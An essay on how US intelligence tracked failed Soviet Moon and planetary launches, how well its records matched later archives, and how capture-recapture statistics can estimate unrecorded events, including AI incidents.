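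The CIA also calculated that all six probes would have arrived too fast to go into orbit around their targets, which left a flyby or an impact. But *Centaurs, Soviets, and Seltzer Seas* (We Need More Science, 2014) describes how both of the 1962 probes carried spherical capsules meant to enter the atmosphere of Venus and perhaps reach the surface. Carter's fact sheet does not mention landers, and it is hard to see how anyone could have deduced one from an orbit.

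Neither of the two Mars attempts of 1960 reached an orbit that analysts could study. The CIA nevertheless reported that the second had followed virtually the same trajectory as the first, so American sensors must have tracked at least part of both ascents. Both rockets failed in the third stage, late enough that stations in Turkey or Iran might have been able to track them. Their identification as Mars attempts may have become firmer only in February 1961, when the same kind of rocket launched a probe that Moscow said was bound for Venus.

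The CIA's fact sheet is slightly wrong, or at least simplified, about the timing of the last stage. It puts the firing after one orbit of the Earth, which fits the Mars launches of 1962, but the Venus probes were supposed to leave after about two-thirds of an orbit.

### Webb's letter to Congress

In August two cosmonauts were in orbit at the same time, in Vostok 3 and Vostok 4. On 3 September Representative George Miller, who chaired the House space committee, told reporters that the agitation since then "borders on panic". The next day he and Senator Robert Kerr, who chaired the equivalent Senate committee, wrote to NASA's Administrator, James Webb. They complained that the Soviet refusal to admit failures cast a shadow over the whole space effort, and asked for anything the government knew about failed planetary probes, for their committees and for the American people.

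Webb replied on 5 September, the date of Carter's memorandum. A NASA chronology, *Astronautical and Aeronautical Events of 1962*, summarises his letter, which listed four attempts to reach Venus and two to reach Mars, with the date of each and the point at which it failed. (The chronology mistakenly dates the first to 1958 instead of 1960.) The details match the CIA's, including the distance of 4.5 million miles at which the one successfully launched probe lost radio contact. The letter gave all six dates, although Carter had told Kennedy that NASA would use the information "obliquely". The speed of the exchange suggests that somebody had arranged it in advance, though none of these documents shows who.

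The government then spread the news. On 6 September the Voice of America began broadcasting it, and its parent agency sent the announcement to newspapers around the world. On 7 September NASA denied that its policy had changed. It said that it still did not release information on Soviet failures and that the letter was "an exception to a continuing policy". In a speech in Houston on 12 September, Kennedy acknowledged that the United States had had failures but said "so have others, even if they do not admit them". Earlier that day a third Soviet Venus probe had become stuck in orbit, a failure that NASA had not promised to report.

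The case for publishing rested on a lopsided comparison between the American and Soviet public records. The United States had lost Mariner 1 in public in July. Someone relying on Soviet announcements would have known of only one Soviet planetary probe, which left Earth orbit in February 1961, and an unusually heavy satellite. Webb's list changed the apparent Soviet record from one out of one to one out of six. It left out the failed Moon launches of 1958 to 1960 because Kerr and Miller had asked only about planetary probes.

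### Publishing the finding and hiding the source

Carter accepted that the government could declassify the facts, because less sensitive sources could account for them. But he warned that publication would invite the public, "and particularly the probing press", to examine how much the United States knew about Soviet activities. If reporters worked out how it knew, Soviet engineers could learn this from the press and perhaps encrypt their telemetry or change its frequencies.

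His covering note appears to propose crediting SPADATS, the satellite-tracking network of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD). This was a sensible cover because the network was publicly known. On 11 September NORAD announced that it had tracked Vostok 3 and Vostok 4 through 112 orbits, and that they had crossed North America 70 times. Soviet officials would not have been surprised that the network had also detected some stranded Venus probes.

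But a satellite-tracking network could explain only the launches that had reached orbit. Webb had also told Congress that two rockets failed in October 1960 before reaching orbit, so an attentive Soviet reader could conclude that the Americans had some way of tracking rockets during ascent. The disclosure does not seem to have done lasting damage, since the NSA was still reading Soviet launch telemetry in great detail when Luna 20 flew in 1972. Carter could not have known that in 1962, and one harmless disclosure would not show that regular disclosures were safe.

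Although Kerr and Miller had both asked for the information, Kerr agreed with Miller that, for reasons of national security, the President should decide what to disclose (Kerr, 1962, *Correspondence Regarding Soviet Space Failures*).

The compromise gave the public conclusions without evidence, so sceptics had to trust a government that was competing with the one it accused. Other countries could in principle have tracked the stranded probes themselves, but the first had burned up in late August and the second fell back on 5 or 6 September, just as the news came out. By then, anyone who wanted to check Webb's list needed existing tracking records.

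### Unregistered launches at the United Nations

Physical evidence did not settle matters either. Early on 5 September 1962, observers in Milwaukee watched Sputnik 4, a Soviet satellite launched in 1960, break into about two dozen pieces. Two policemen in Manitowoc, Wisconsin, found a 20-pound (9 kg) lump of metal in the street, too hot to touch. Scientists at Los Alamos found that the metal had the same kind of radioactivity as iron meteorites, which meant that it had spent a long time above the atmosphere. On 14 September the United States offered most of it to Platon Morozov, the Soviet delegate on the UN's outer space committee, who refused it, saying, "We do not know to whom it belongs."

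The UN also kept a register of launches. In December 1961 the General Assembly called on countries to report the objects they sent into orbit or beyond. LePage writes that international agreements required Moscow to announce its stranded probes, but an Assembly resolution of this kind was not binding. The Soviet Union did file reports. UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1962), a catalogue entry from the UN's space office, records one dated 21 December 1962, with information up to 1 November.

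On 6 June 1963 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, wrote to the Secretary-General about six vehicles that the Soviet Union had put into orbit but not reported. *Outer Space Co-Operation in the United Nations* (1963), a law journal article, cites the letter as UN document A/AC.105/15. Stevenson was probably referring to the five planetary probes stranded in the second half of 1962 and the Moon probe of 4 January 1963, none of which Moscow had announced.

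The Soviet Union replied that summer. In the State Department memorandum *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, Cleveland and Meeker called the reply "hostile in tone" but milder than earlier Soviet propaganda on some points. The Soviet mission issued it as a press release rather than circulating it as an official UN document. The State Department's historians did not find the text, so it is unclear whether the Soviet Union denied the six launches or only objected to the complaint. That November, the Soviet Union began giving Cosmos numbers to stranded deep-space craft.

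In the June letter, the United States said it registered everything it launched into orbit or beyond. But in September 1962 the British magazine *Flight International* had reported a "mystery" satellite that was on no official American list. A spokesman called the satellite's attribution to the US Air Force a "scientific guess" based on earlier launches. Outsiders were identifying secret American launches much as the CIA identified Soviet ones.

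### Sputnik 20 and Luna 1958A

Western names for unannounced missions followed two systems. Craft that reached orbit received Sputnik numbers, continuing the series that had begun in 1957. Carter's fact sheet already calls the stranded Venus probe of February 1961 "Sputnik VII", but it identifies the launches of August and September 1962 only by date. LePage credits the later numbers to "the West" without naming an agency. The count included announced craft, so Mars 1 took the number between Sputnik 22 and Sputnik 24.

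The usual name for a rocket that never reached orbit combined a programme, a year and a letter, as in Luna 1958A or Venera 1964B. It is also unclear who coined these names. The letters gave the order of the known failures within a year, so researchers who later found an earlier failure had to either give it a letter out of sequence or relabel the ones after it.

The two naming systems differed in how much they specified. "Sputnik 20" meant only that a Soviet object had reached orbit, which radar could confirm. "Luna 1958A" specified a destination for a craft that had been destroyed within minutes of launch, so the failures with the least evidence had the most specific names.

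NASA used the lettered names in a list of Soviet failures and "tentatively identified" missions, but it rejects them in its chronicle of deep-space flights. The list also gives the rockets Western names, such as SL-6/A-2-e for the 8K78. SL-6 was the Defense Department's number, and the final "e" stood for an escape stage.

The compilers did not define the words they used to express confidence. They described at least seven missions as "tentatively identified", including Luna 1965A as a lander and Luna 1966A as an orbiter. They wrote that five others, three of them from 1958, were "believed" to have been aimed at the Moon. They called two 1960 launches attempts to photograph the Moon's far side, without any qualification. A reader cannot tell from the wording whether a "believed" mission had better evidence behind it than a "tentatively identified" one.

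Some of the caution is about whether the rocket failed at all. The entry for Venera 1965A gives its purpose, a Venus flyby, as fact, but the failure of its launcher only as a belief. For Luna 1965A, both the purpose and the failure are uncertain. Someone counting Soviet launch failures needs to know only whether each launch failed, but someone working out how often Venus probes failed also needs to know each probe's target.

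## What Soviet archives later showed about the Western record

How closely the Western record matches the Soviet archives depends on which launches are counted. Soviet engineers launched Moon hardware in three overlapping programmes: the robotic Luna probes, the later Zond craft (designed to carry cosmonauts around the Moon but flown without them) and the N1 rocket. The totals below cover only the Luna series, from 1958 to 1976.

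### Forty-four Luna launches

The mission list at RussianSpaceWeb has 46 Soviet launches in those years, of which 44 count as Luna missions. The other two are Zond 3, a planetary craft on a test flight, and Cosmos 159, which was launched in May 1967 and meant to stay in a high Earth orbit, where controllers could practise tracking future Moon orbiters.

| Years | Received a Luna number | Stranded in Earth orbit | Never reached orbit | All launches | Reached their goal |
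|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1960 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 1963–1965 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 1966–1968 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 1969–1976 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 15 | 44 | 15 |

Nine of the 24 numbered Lunas failed. Luna 1 was supposed to hit the Moon and missed, Lunas 4 to 8 missed or crashed, Lunas 15 and 18 crashed, and Luna 23 was damaged on landing. Someone who followed the Soviet announcements and knew what each probe was for would have calculated a failure rate of 9 in 24, or 38%. With every launch included, the rate is 29 in 44, or 66%.

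The announcements were even more misleading about the rockets. Moscow gave Luna numbers only to probes that left for the Moon, so the numbered series contained no launch failures. But 20 of the 44 launches (45%) failed to send their probe toward the Moon. Five of these left a craft in orbit, where foreign radar could find it, and Moscow gave four of the five a Cosmos number. The other fifteen, three-quarters of the hidden failures, never reached orbit and were harder for outsiders to detect.

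One of the fifteen is odd because the probe never went into orbit but was in space for longer than some of the craft that did. On 15 April 1960 the last engine stopped slightly too early, and the probe climbed to about 200,000 km, roughly halfway to the Moon, before falling back. A trip that high takes about four days.

In a secret 1964 document, the CIA wrote that well over a third of Soviet space launches had failed, but that secrecy had made the programme look almost faultless. The Black Vault (2019), a website that collects declassified documents, reproduces the passage. The figure covers every type of spacecraft, so it is not directly comparable with the 66% for the Luna series. Only two of the first 14 Luna launches had reached their goal by the end of April 1964, and more reliable Earth satellites must have lowered the overall failure rate.

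Reconnaissance satellite launches later lowered the overall failure rate much further. *The Soviet Space Program*, a top-secret CIA estimate dated 19 June 1969, counts 158 launches and attempts in the two years to March 1969. The log at the back marks about 20 of them, or one in eight, as failures. Applying that average to Moon probes would have greatly underestimated how often they failed.

### Eighteen entries for fifteen failures

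Recall and precision measure how good an outside record is. Recall is the share of real failures that the record includes, and precision is the share of its entries that were real failures, correctly identified.

recall = real failures in the record ÷ all real failures

precision = real failures in the record ÷ all entries in the record

A compiler who records every rumour will tend to miss few failures but include some that never happened. Waiting for proof tends to reduce the false entries but leave out more real failures.

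NASA's list of Soviet failures and tentatively identified missions includes 18 entries for Luna launches that failed to reach orbit. All 15 real failures are on the list, so its recall is 100%. The other three entries match no known launch, so its precision is 15 in 18, or 83%.

The best-known false entry is Luna 1969B, supposedly an attempt to bring back lunar soil. *Chronology of Lunar and Planetary Exploration* (Williams, 2007), a NASA web page, dates it to 15 April 1969. A probe of that kind needed a Proton, the heavy rocket that launched the later Lunas, and no Proton flew between 2 April and 14 June. A smaller rocket put a reconnaissance satellite, Cosmos 279, into orbit on 15 April. Another version of the entry gives 30 April, when neither type of rocket flew. The CIA log, completed that June, lists no failed launch between 2 April and 14 June, so it probably wasn't the source of the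 mistake.

Luna 1966A has the same problem. Williams lists it as a possible Moon orbiter lost on 30 April 1966, but the R-7 family, which launched all the Lunas of that period, did not fly between its launches on 25 April and 6 May. Analysts could have mistaken the failed R-7 launch of a Molniya communications satellite on 27 March for a Moon launch, but that was more than a month earlier.

NASA's list has two Luna failures for February 1970. Luna 1970A was a real launch on 6 February that failed when a faulty pressure reading shut down the first stage after 128 seconds. Luna 1970B supposedly fell into the Pacific when its Proton failed on 19 February, but no Proton flew between 6 February and August. The entry could be a copying error, since a Proton carrying a Moon rover was lost on 19 February 1969, but that rocket exploded within a minute of launch and came down on Soviet territory.

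A compiler can also count a real failure twice. Williams lists both Cosmos 96 and a separate launch failure, Venera 1965A, on 23 November 1965. Only one Venus rocket flew that day. Its third-stage engine exploded near the end of the ascent, but the probe still reached orbit and was stranded there. Observers with evidence of both the explosion and the stranded probe might have taken them for two missions.

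NASA's list describes six of the 18 Luna entries as "tentatively identified", and only three of those six were real. The other 12 were all real, including the five missions "believed" to have been aimed at the Moon. The tentative entries were therefore less reliable, but this does not show how well analysts judged their evidence in the 1960s, because the compilers may have removed the word "tentatively" wherever Soviet sources had confirmed a launch.

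They certainly used such sources. The list reports that engines 12 and 24 of the first N1 shut down within seconds of lift-off, and that a loose rubber plug blocked a fuel line in a Proton in 1967. A radar in Turkey could not have revealed either fact. The letters in the names are further evidence. The Proton that exploded with the rover in February 1969 appears as Luna 1969A, and a probe lost that June as Luna 1969C. American intelligence did not know about the February failure at the time, so the June launch would have been Luna 1969A in a list drawn up that summer.

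NASA's 100% recall therefore measures what researchers knew decades later. Finding out how much Western observers knew during the space race requires documents they wrote at the time.

### What the CIA had on record in 1961, 1962 and 1969

The earliest of these documents is the CIA's *Soviet Technical Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, dated 25 April 1961. Its account of the Moon programme covers only "Luniks" I, II and III, the three successful departures of 1959. It lists none of the six Moon launches that failed between 1958 and 1960, which would put its recall for that group at zero. It seems the CIA either did not know of these failures or chose to leave them out, rather than omitting them by accident, because the document reports other failures two paragraphs later, including what appeared to be two lost planetary probes in October 1960.

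The analysts may have counted a few failed space launches that they did not describe. They wrote that space vehicles made up more than a third of all launches from Tyuratam, and that about 35 missile tests there had been generally successful. They named 16 spacecraft (eleven Sputniks, three Luniks and the two probes lost in October). That is only 31% of 51 launches, and failed missile tests would lower the share further. A share above a third would require at least 18 space launches. This is weak evidence, because "about 35" is imprecise and the CIA censored parts of the estimate before releasing it.

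Some of the six would have been very hard to detect. One rocket broke up less than half a second after lift-off, and two others lasted under two minutes. The probe that climbed to 200,000 km in April 1960 should have been easier, because it spent days above the horizon of one Western station or another. A note in the CIA's estimate may explain why it was missed. The CIA wrote that the West had a "very limited" ability to intercept signals from Soviet Moon probes, partly because Soviet controllers probably switched on the transmitters only when the probes were over Soviet territory.

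The CIA did much better with planetary launches. Soviet records confirm all six in its September 1962 fact sheet and show no others before that date, so its recall and precision were both six out of six. Moscow had announced two of them, and the analysts had to find the other four without help. Those four were comparatively easy to find because two were stranded in orbit and two failed late in the ascent.

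The 1969 estimate is a harder test because its log lists the date and outcome of every launch the analysts knew of from January 1967 to mid-June 1969. Only three Luna probes failed to reach orbit in that period, too few to judge by, so the table below also includes the Zond, N1 and Mars launches.

| Launch date | Payload | Where the rocket failed | In the CIA's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1967 | Zond | First stage, shut down at 97 seconds | No |
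| 22 November 1967 | Zond | Second stage, at 125 seconds | Yes |
| 7 February 1968 | Luna orbiter | Third stage, at 525 seconds | Yes |
| 22 April 1968 | Zond | Second stage | Yes |
| 20 January 1969 | Zond | Second stage, then third | Yes |
| 19 February 1969 | Luna rover | First stage, after about 51 seconds | No |
| 21 February 1969 | Zond capsule on the first N1 | First stage, at about 70 seconds | No |
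| 27 March 1969 | Mars probe | Third stage | Yes |
| 2 April 1969 | Mars probe | First stage, hit the ground at about 40 seconds | Yes |
| 14 June 1969 | Luna soil return | Fourth stage | Yes |

The log contains seven of the ten failures, including five of the eight lunar ones, and has no false entries in this group. It includes all six rockets that reached the second stage but only one of the four that failed during the first. This is roughly what one would expect, because the radar horizon hid the first part of every flight from the stations in Turkey.

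The exception is the Mars launch of 2 April 1969, which ended sooner than any of the three launches that analysts missed. The estimate states that the rocket "failed shortly after launch" but does not explain how analysts knew. They may have been expecting the launch, because a Mars probe had failed six days earlier and the CIA had noticed that the Soviets launched a backup on almost every planetary mission. That would explain why they were watching, but not what they detected. One possibility is that they intercepted messages from the launch site.

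The CIA missed two Proton failures, but this hardly changed its estimate of the rocket's failure rate. It reported that the four-stage version had failed in 7 of 11 flights (64%), when the true figure was 9 of 13 (69%). The CIA's own log marks eight of the 11 flights as failures, apparently because it includes a March 1967 test that Soviet records treat as a success. An undetected failure is left out of both the failure count and the launch count, so the estimated rate for a rocket that usually failed was not far off.

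Missing one launch could mislead analysts about a new rocket's entire record. The estimate says that the N1, which American analysts called the J-vehicle, "has not been flown" and that there was no evidence of major technical difficulties, although an N1 launch had ended in an explosion four months earlier.

### Two failures reported as one cancellation

The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* uses declassified cables to reconstruct what American analysts expected in February 1969. On 6 February the NSA reported that the Soviets would most likely attempt an uncrewed flight around the Moon on the 17th. The tracking ship *Komarov* had orders to go to Havana, its usual station for such flights. By 15 February other ships were still out of position, and the NSA moved its forecast to the 21st or 22nd.

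Those dates were less convenient for a direct flight to the Moon, so analysts concluded that the craft would probably go into a parking orbit first, which was the plan for the rover. They did not realise that the Soviets were running countdowns for two launches at the same time, a Proton with the rover on 19 February and the first N1 two days later.

The Proton carried the first Lunokhod, an automatic Moon rover. The rover and its landing stage together weighed about 5.7 tonnes and carried an X-ray telescope and a laser reflector. Siddiqi lists the mission as "no name" because the Soviet Union never named it. About 51 seconds into the flight, the cover around the probe broke up, and the debris ruptured the rocket's tanks. Pieces of the rover's radioactive power source fell on Soviet territory. No American sensor is known to have detected any of this.

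The N1 lifted off at 12:18 Moscow time on 21 February. An oxidiser pipe burst at 66 seconds, at an altitude of about 30 km, and the resulting fire shut down the whole first stage. The wreckage landed some 50 km from the pad. On the same day the NSA issued a summary headed "Major Soviet Space Event Cancelled". The NSA based this on the departure of two support ships from their positions, which suggested that nothing would happen that month.

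The analysts were less certain than the heading implies. One cable reported extensive signs of preparation for a launch on about 22 February but no detected attempt, and noted that two ships were still waiting in the South Atlantic. Soviet civil aviation authorities had also closed the Tyuratam area to aircraft on the 21st. In another cable, analysts gave 19 February as the most likely date. They thought the launch had probably been called off, but added that the rocket might have flown and "failed very early in flight", as the Proton in fact had.

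An American cable in early July left out this doubt and stated that the February mission "was canceled prior to any actual launch attempt", although nobody seems to have found new evidence in between. The analysts had mistaken the signs of two launches for signs of one, then recorded that launch as never having taken place. Anyone working only from the later cable would have had no reason to look for a failure.

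Photographs did not correct the mistake. The pads were undamaged, and The Space Review notes that the photo-interpreters had no reason to search for debris so far downrange. British intelligence was rumoured to have known about the N1 failure. Sayre Stevens, who had worked in the CIA's space division, dismissed the rumours in 2003, arguing that the British would have enjoyed telling the Americans something they had missed, but he allowed that the British might have picked up some other sign.

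### Six weeks to identify an explosion

The second N1 exploded on the evening of 3 July 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 left for the Moon. American analysts were again expecting an uncrewed flight around the Moon, presumably on a Proton. A reconnaissance satellite had photographed an N1 on its pad on 11 June, but the photo-interpreters could see that it was a test model because it had no escape tower. The rocket that flew arrived at the other pad a few days later.

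The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 2)* describes the cables from the next few days. On 27 June the NSA used the movements of tracking and recovery ships to predict a launch in the first week of July. By 1 July two of the ships were in position to support a departure for the Moon on the 5th or 6th.

On 3 July the agency reported that the launch site was active and the ships were ready, but that there was no indication of a launch. It said an early failure was possible, but that it had "no strong reflections to support this". The N1 in fact rose about 200 metres before most of its engines shut down, then fell back and destroyed the pad. It was far too low for any radar in Turkey to detect, and the type of American infrared warning satellite that recorded the 1971 failure was not yet in service.

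The analysts got their first clue when the ships left their stations, after what may have been a coded message ending the operation. A new cable then reported a "probable early in-flight failure". This was still a guess, since the ships would also have left if the countdown had stopped at the last moment. On 5 July the NSA still allowed that the launch might have been cancelled, and it thought the rocket might have been a Proton.

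President Nixon's intelligence brief of the same day was more definite, reporting that a major uncrewed launch towards the Moon had failed on the pad or early in flight. The extra confidence may have come from intercepted Soviet messages. The CIA bulletin of 15 August, quoted in The Space Review, says that communications intercepted on 3 July had disclosed a booster failure. Melvin Laird, who was Secretary of Defense at the time, also recalled such intercepts in 2007. Several Soviet witnesses to the explosion, including cosmonauts, went to the American embassy's Independence Day party the next day, but none of them mentioned it.

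The messages established that a rocket had exploded but apparently not which one. Some analysts suspected the N1, partly because one cable had noted signs of an unfamiliar launch vehicle or flight plan. Satellite film of 3 August, which the interpreter Jack Rooney examined in mid-August, showed that they were right. One of the two N1 pads was covered in scorch marks, the gratings over its flame trenches were gone, and one of its lightning towers was lying on the ground. The Protons flew from a separate group of pads several kilometres away, so the location alone ruled them out. The bulletin of 15 August was titled "Largest Soviet Booster Explodes at Complex J". It had taken analysts six weeks to go from having no indication of a launch to identifying the rocket.

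As Stevens remembered it, the July explosion also led to the discovery of the earlier one. Once the photo-interpreters knew that an N1 had blown up, they searched downrange and found the wreckage of another. The CIA could not tell when it had fallen, and so could not connect it with the launch that the NSA had reported as cancelled in February.

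## Estimating failures that no observer recorded

The CIA's 1969 log contained seven of the ten failed launches to the Moon and Mars since September 1967. Nobody could have calculated that share at the time, because the analysts had missed the other three. Statisticians can estimate a total from incomplete records before any archive opens. Biologists developed several of these methods to count animals, and researchers now use them to count infections and wartime killings. All of the methods use the recorded events to estimate how often observers miss one, so they give wrong estimates when the missed events are of a different kind from the recorded ones.

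### Dividing by the chance of detection

If observers detect each event with a known probability p, and have detected n events, the estimated total is:

N̂ = n / p

If sensors catch 30% of failures and have recorded six, the estimated total is about 20. The standard error, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(n(1 − p))/p, where n is the number of failures recorded and p is the share the sensors catch. Here that is almost seven, so the true number could easily be 14 or 27.

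When some events are easier to detect than others, the total can be estimated by counting each detected event as 1/p events, where p is the probability of detecting an event of that kind. The CIA's log had all six later-stage failures but only one of the four first-stage failures. At those detection rates, the six later-stage failures count once each and the one first-stage failure counts four times, for a total of ten. This example is circular, because the rates come from the same ten launches. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) applies this kind of weighting to crime. If a type of crime has a one-in-three chance of reaching the police, each recorded crime of that type counts as three.

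The main difficulty is estimating p, the probability that an outside observer detects a failure. An engineer can calculate a radar's horizon, but there is no comparable calculation for the chance that a journalist will hear about a misbehaving AI agent. Researchers could stage harmless incidents and count the ones outsiders notice, although staged incidents might be more conspicuous than real ones. Weighting also cannot account for events that had no chance of detection, because they never enter the record.

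### Two overlapping lists

With two lists of the same events, researchers can estimate the chance of detection from the lists themselves. Call the lengths of the lists n₁ and n₂, and the number of events on both m. If the lists are independent, the share of list 2 that also appears on list 1 should be about the same as the share of all events that appears on list 1:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, and so N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m

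This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, the simplest form of capture-recapture. Petersen published it in 1896 to estimate how many young plaice were entering a Danish fjord (Hjort 2026, *Counting the uncounted*).

Suppose one list of AI incidents has 20 entries, another has 15, and 10 incidents are on both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five are apparently missing from both.

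The formula becomes unstable when the overlap is small, and with no overlap at all it gives infinity. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which applies the method to astronomy, recommends a correction by Chapman that avoids this:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the two lists of incidents, it gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 = 29.5. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives the usual formula for its variance, the square of the standard error:

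Var = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The variance is 11.6, which gives a standard error of 3.4 and a 95% interval of about 23 to 36. The lists already contain 25 incidents, so the lower end is really 25.

Now suppose that 20 more incidents happened inside a company and left no trace that the compiler of either list could have found. The true total is then 50, but n₁, n₂ and m have not changed, so the estimate is still 30 and the upper end of its interval is still 36. Both would be the same with 200 such incidents.

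### What the two-list formula assumes

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) sets out five assumptions:

- The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of events.
- Researchers can match the entries exactly.
- Neither list contains false entries or duplicates.
- The lists are independent, so an event's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other.
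- Every event has an equal chance of being listed, on at least one of the two lists.

Matching errors change the overlap. If researchers miss two of the ten matches in the example, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5, and if they make two false matches, it falls to 25. Matching can be hard, as it is for Cosmos 96, which NASA's list counts twice, and for the breaches that four AI companies disclosed separately. False entries also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Adding three to the longer list, as many as NASA's list of Luna launch failures contains, would raise the estimate from 30 to 34.5.

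Independence is the assumption that causes the most trouble. Statisticians measure dependence with the odds ratio, θ, which is 1 for independent lists and more than 1 if events on one list are more likely to be on the other. When b events are only on list 1 and c only on list 2, the number on neither is:

n₀ = θ × b × c / m

In the example, the number of missed incidents is 5θ. If θ is 1, the lists have missed five incidents and the total is 30. If θ is 5, they have missed 25 and the total is 50, the same as in the case with 20 untraceable incidents. The three counts are identical either way. As *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) notes, nobody can verify independence from such data, so independence has to come from the way the lists are compiled.

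Lists of incidents probably tend to have an odds ratio above 1, because a news story prompts other people to write the event down. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* suggests the same may be true of hospital data, since the doctors who code a case are often responsible for notifying the other registers too. Positive dependence makes the estimate too low. Researchers can at least try different values of θ. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) did something similar for conflict deaths and found that allowing for slight positive dependence hardly changed the estimate, but allowing for stronger dependence raised it considerably.

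The method can still work well if one list is nearly complete. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared official death records for 2015 with The Counted, the *Guardian*'s database of people killed by the police, compiled from news reports. They removed 60 of the database's 1,146 cases because those cases did not fit the official definition. They could not match another 95 to a death record, so they divided these between the groups in the same proportions as the rest.

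There were 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only in The Counted and 36 only in the official records. The formula gives 599 × 36 / 487, or 44 deaths on neither list, for a total of 1,166. The official records included 45% of that total and the newspaper 93%. The lists may well be dependent, because police departments supply information to both reporters and coroners. But when Feldman and colleagues assumed the strongest dependence found in a set of earlier studies, which was between lists of killings in Syria, the total rose only to 1,233. Because the newspaper had missed so few deaths, the estimate of deaths on neither list was small, and even a large odds ratio added few to the total.

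### Launch sensors with the same blind spot

Two lists can be dependent even if their compilers never communicate, because some events are harder for everyone to detect. Call an event's chances of being on the two lists p₁ and p₂. On average, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate then comes out at about:

N × (average p₁ × average p₂) / (average of p₁ × p₂)

In the example with 50 incidents, the first list has 40% of them, the second has 30%, and 20% are on both, so the estimate is 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 30.

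The radar near Diyarbakir and the American listening posts used different equipment to detect different traces, so a fault in the radar would not have stopped the radio receivers. But the horizon hid the first part of every flight from both, so they were not independent sources. The CIA's log does not show which sensor detected which failure, but suppose the radar had recorded five of the six late failures and the listening posts four, with three in common. The estimated total would be 5 × 4 / 3, or 6.7, and analysts would have concluded that they had missed at most one failure, when they had missed four, all in the first stage.

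Another radar in Turkey would have increased the overlap and made this estimate look more reliable, but the estimate still would not have covered failures at low altitudes. Analysts needed a sensor with a different blind spot, such as the infrared satellite that detected from above the N1 failure in 1971.

The opposite error occurs when the sensors detect different kinds of failure. Photographs recorded explosions on the pad and radar recorded failures late in the ascent, so the two lists would have had almost nothing in common. The formula would then have greatly overestimated the number of missing failures, because under its assumptions a small overlap means that both lists are very incomplete.

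### Three or more lists

Three lists divide the events into eight groups, according to which lists each event is on. Researchers can count seven of the groups and have to estimate the eighth, the events on no list. They usually do so with a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of the expected number in each group:

log μ = a + b₁i + b₂j + b₃k + c₁₂ij + c₁₃ik + c₂₃jk + d ijk

Here i, j and k are each 1 if the event is on the corresponding list and 0 if not. The b terms reflect how much each list catches, the c terms allow for dependence between pairs of lists, and d allows for dependence that involves all three. The model has eight unknowns and researchers have only seven counts, so they set d to zero. Using three lists therefore relaxes the independence assumption but does not remove it. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a French study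 of children, fitted eight versions with different pair terms, but had to set d to zero in all of them.

With all three pair terms included, the number of events on no list is:

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

The subscripts show which lists the events are on, so n₁₁₀ is the number of events on lists 1 and 2 but not 3. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) uses an equivalent formula that also lets the chance of being listed vary with characteristics such as age. It estimates 59,441 deaths in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024, about 26% more than the official count and about 10% fewer than earlier estimates.

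Setting d to zero means assuming that the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is the same for events on list 3 as for events that are not. A great deal can depend on this. Hjort analysed three lists of people killed in Guatemala between 1978 and 1995, which contain 47,803 different people:

| On which lists | People |
|---|---|
| All three | 393 |
| 1 and 2 only | 3,943 |
| 1 and 3 only | 634 |
| 2 and 3 only | 898 |
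| 1 only | 15,955 |
| 2 only | 19,663 |
| 3 only | 6,317 |

If all three lists are independent, Hjort's estimate of the total is 138,576. But lists 1 and 2 give about 120,000 by the Lincoln-Petersen formula, while lists 1 and 3 give about 168,000, which is evidence against independence. Hjort prefers a model with extra terms for people on list 3 only and people on all three lists. It gives 127,314, with a 95% interval of 124,341 to 130,415.

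The standard formula with d set to zero gives a very different total of about 395,000, including about 347,000 people on no list. Among people on list 3, the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 is 4.4. The standard formula applies that ratio to everyone else, while Hjort's preferred model in effect assumes a ratio of 1 for them. Both reproduce the seven counts closely, so fit gives little reason to choose either. The estimate of 395,000 is not necessarily better, but the difference shows that an interval of plus or minus 3,000 leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it takes the model as given.

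The small number of launches and AI incidents is also a problem. If analysts had divided the 15 Luna launches that never reached orbit into seven groups, several groups would probably have been empty, and a zero in certain groups makes the formula useless. Even 1,562 incidents can be too few. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) found that when the incidents were divided by period, regression models with dependence between lists often failed to give a stable answer.

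Zens and Sigman used a model that sorts incidents into unseen classes, each with its own chances of being reported, and estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents took place from 2014 to 2025. The chance of a report was just over 60% for incidents with few deaths and about 75% for larger ones. All the data came from one database, whose staff had noted which kinds of source reported each incident. Zens and Sigman therefore claim to estimate only the incidents missing from that database, and they describe the assumptions of all such methods as fundamentally untestable. Anyone using this method on a public database of AI incidents would face the same limits.

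### Checking a developer's report against known incidents

The two-list formula also provides a way to check a company's own report. Outsiders take the incidents they already know about and see how many of them the company has included:

completeness = known incidents in the report / all known incidents

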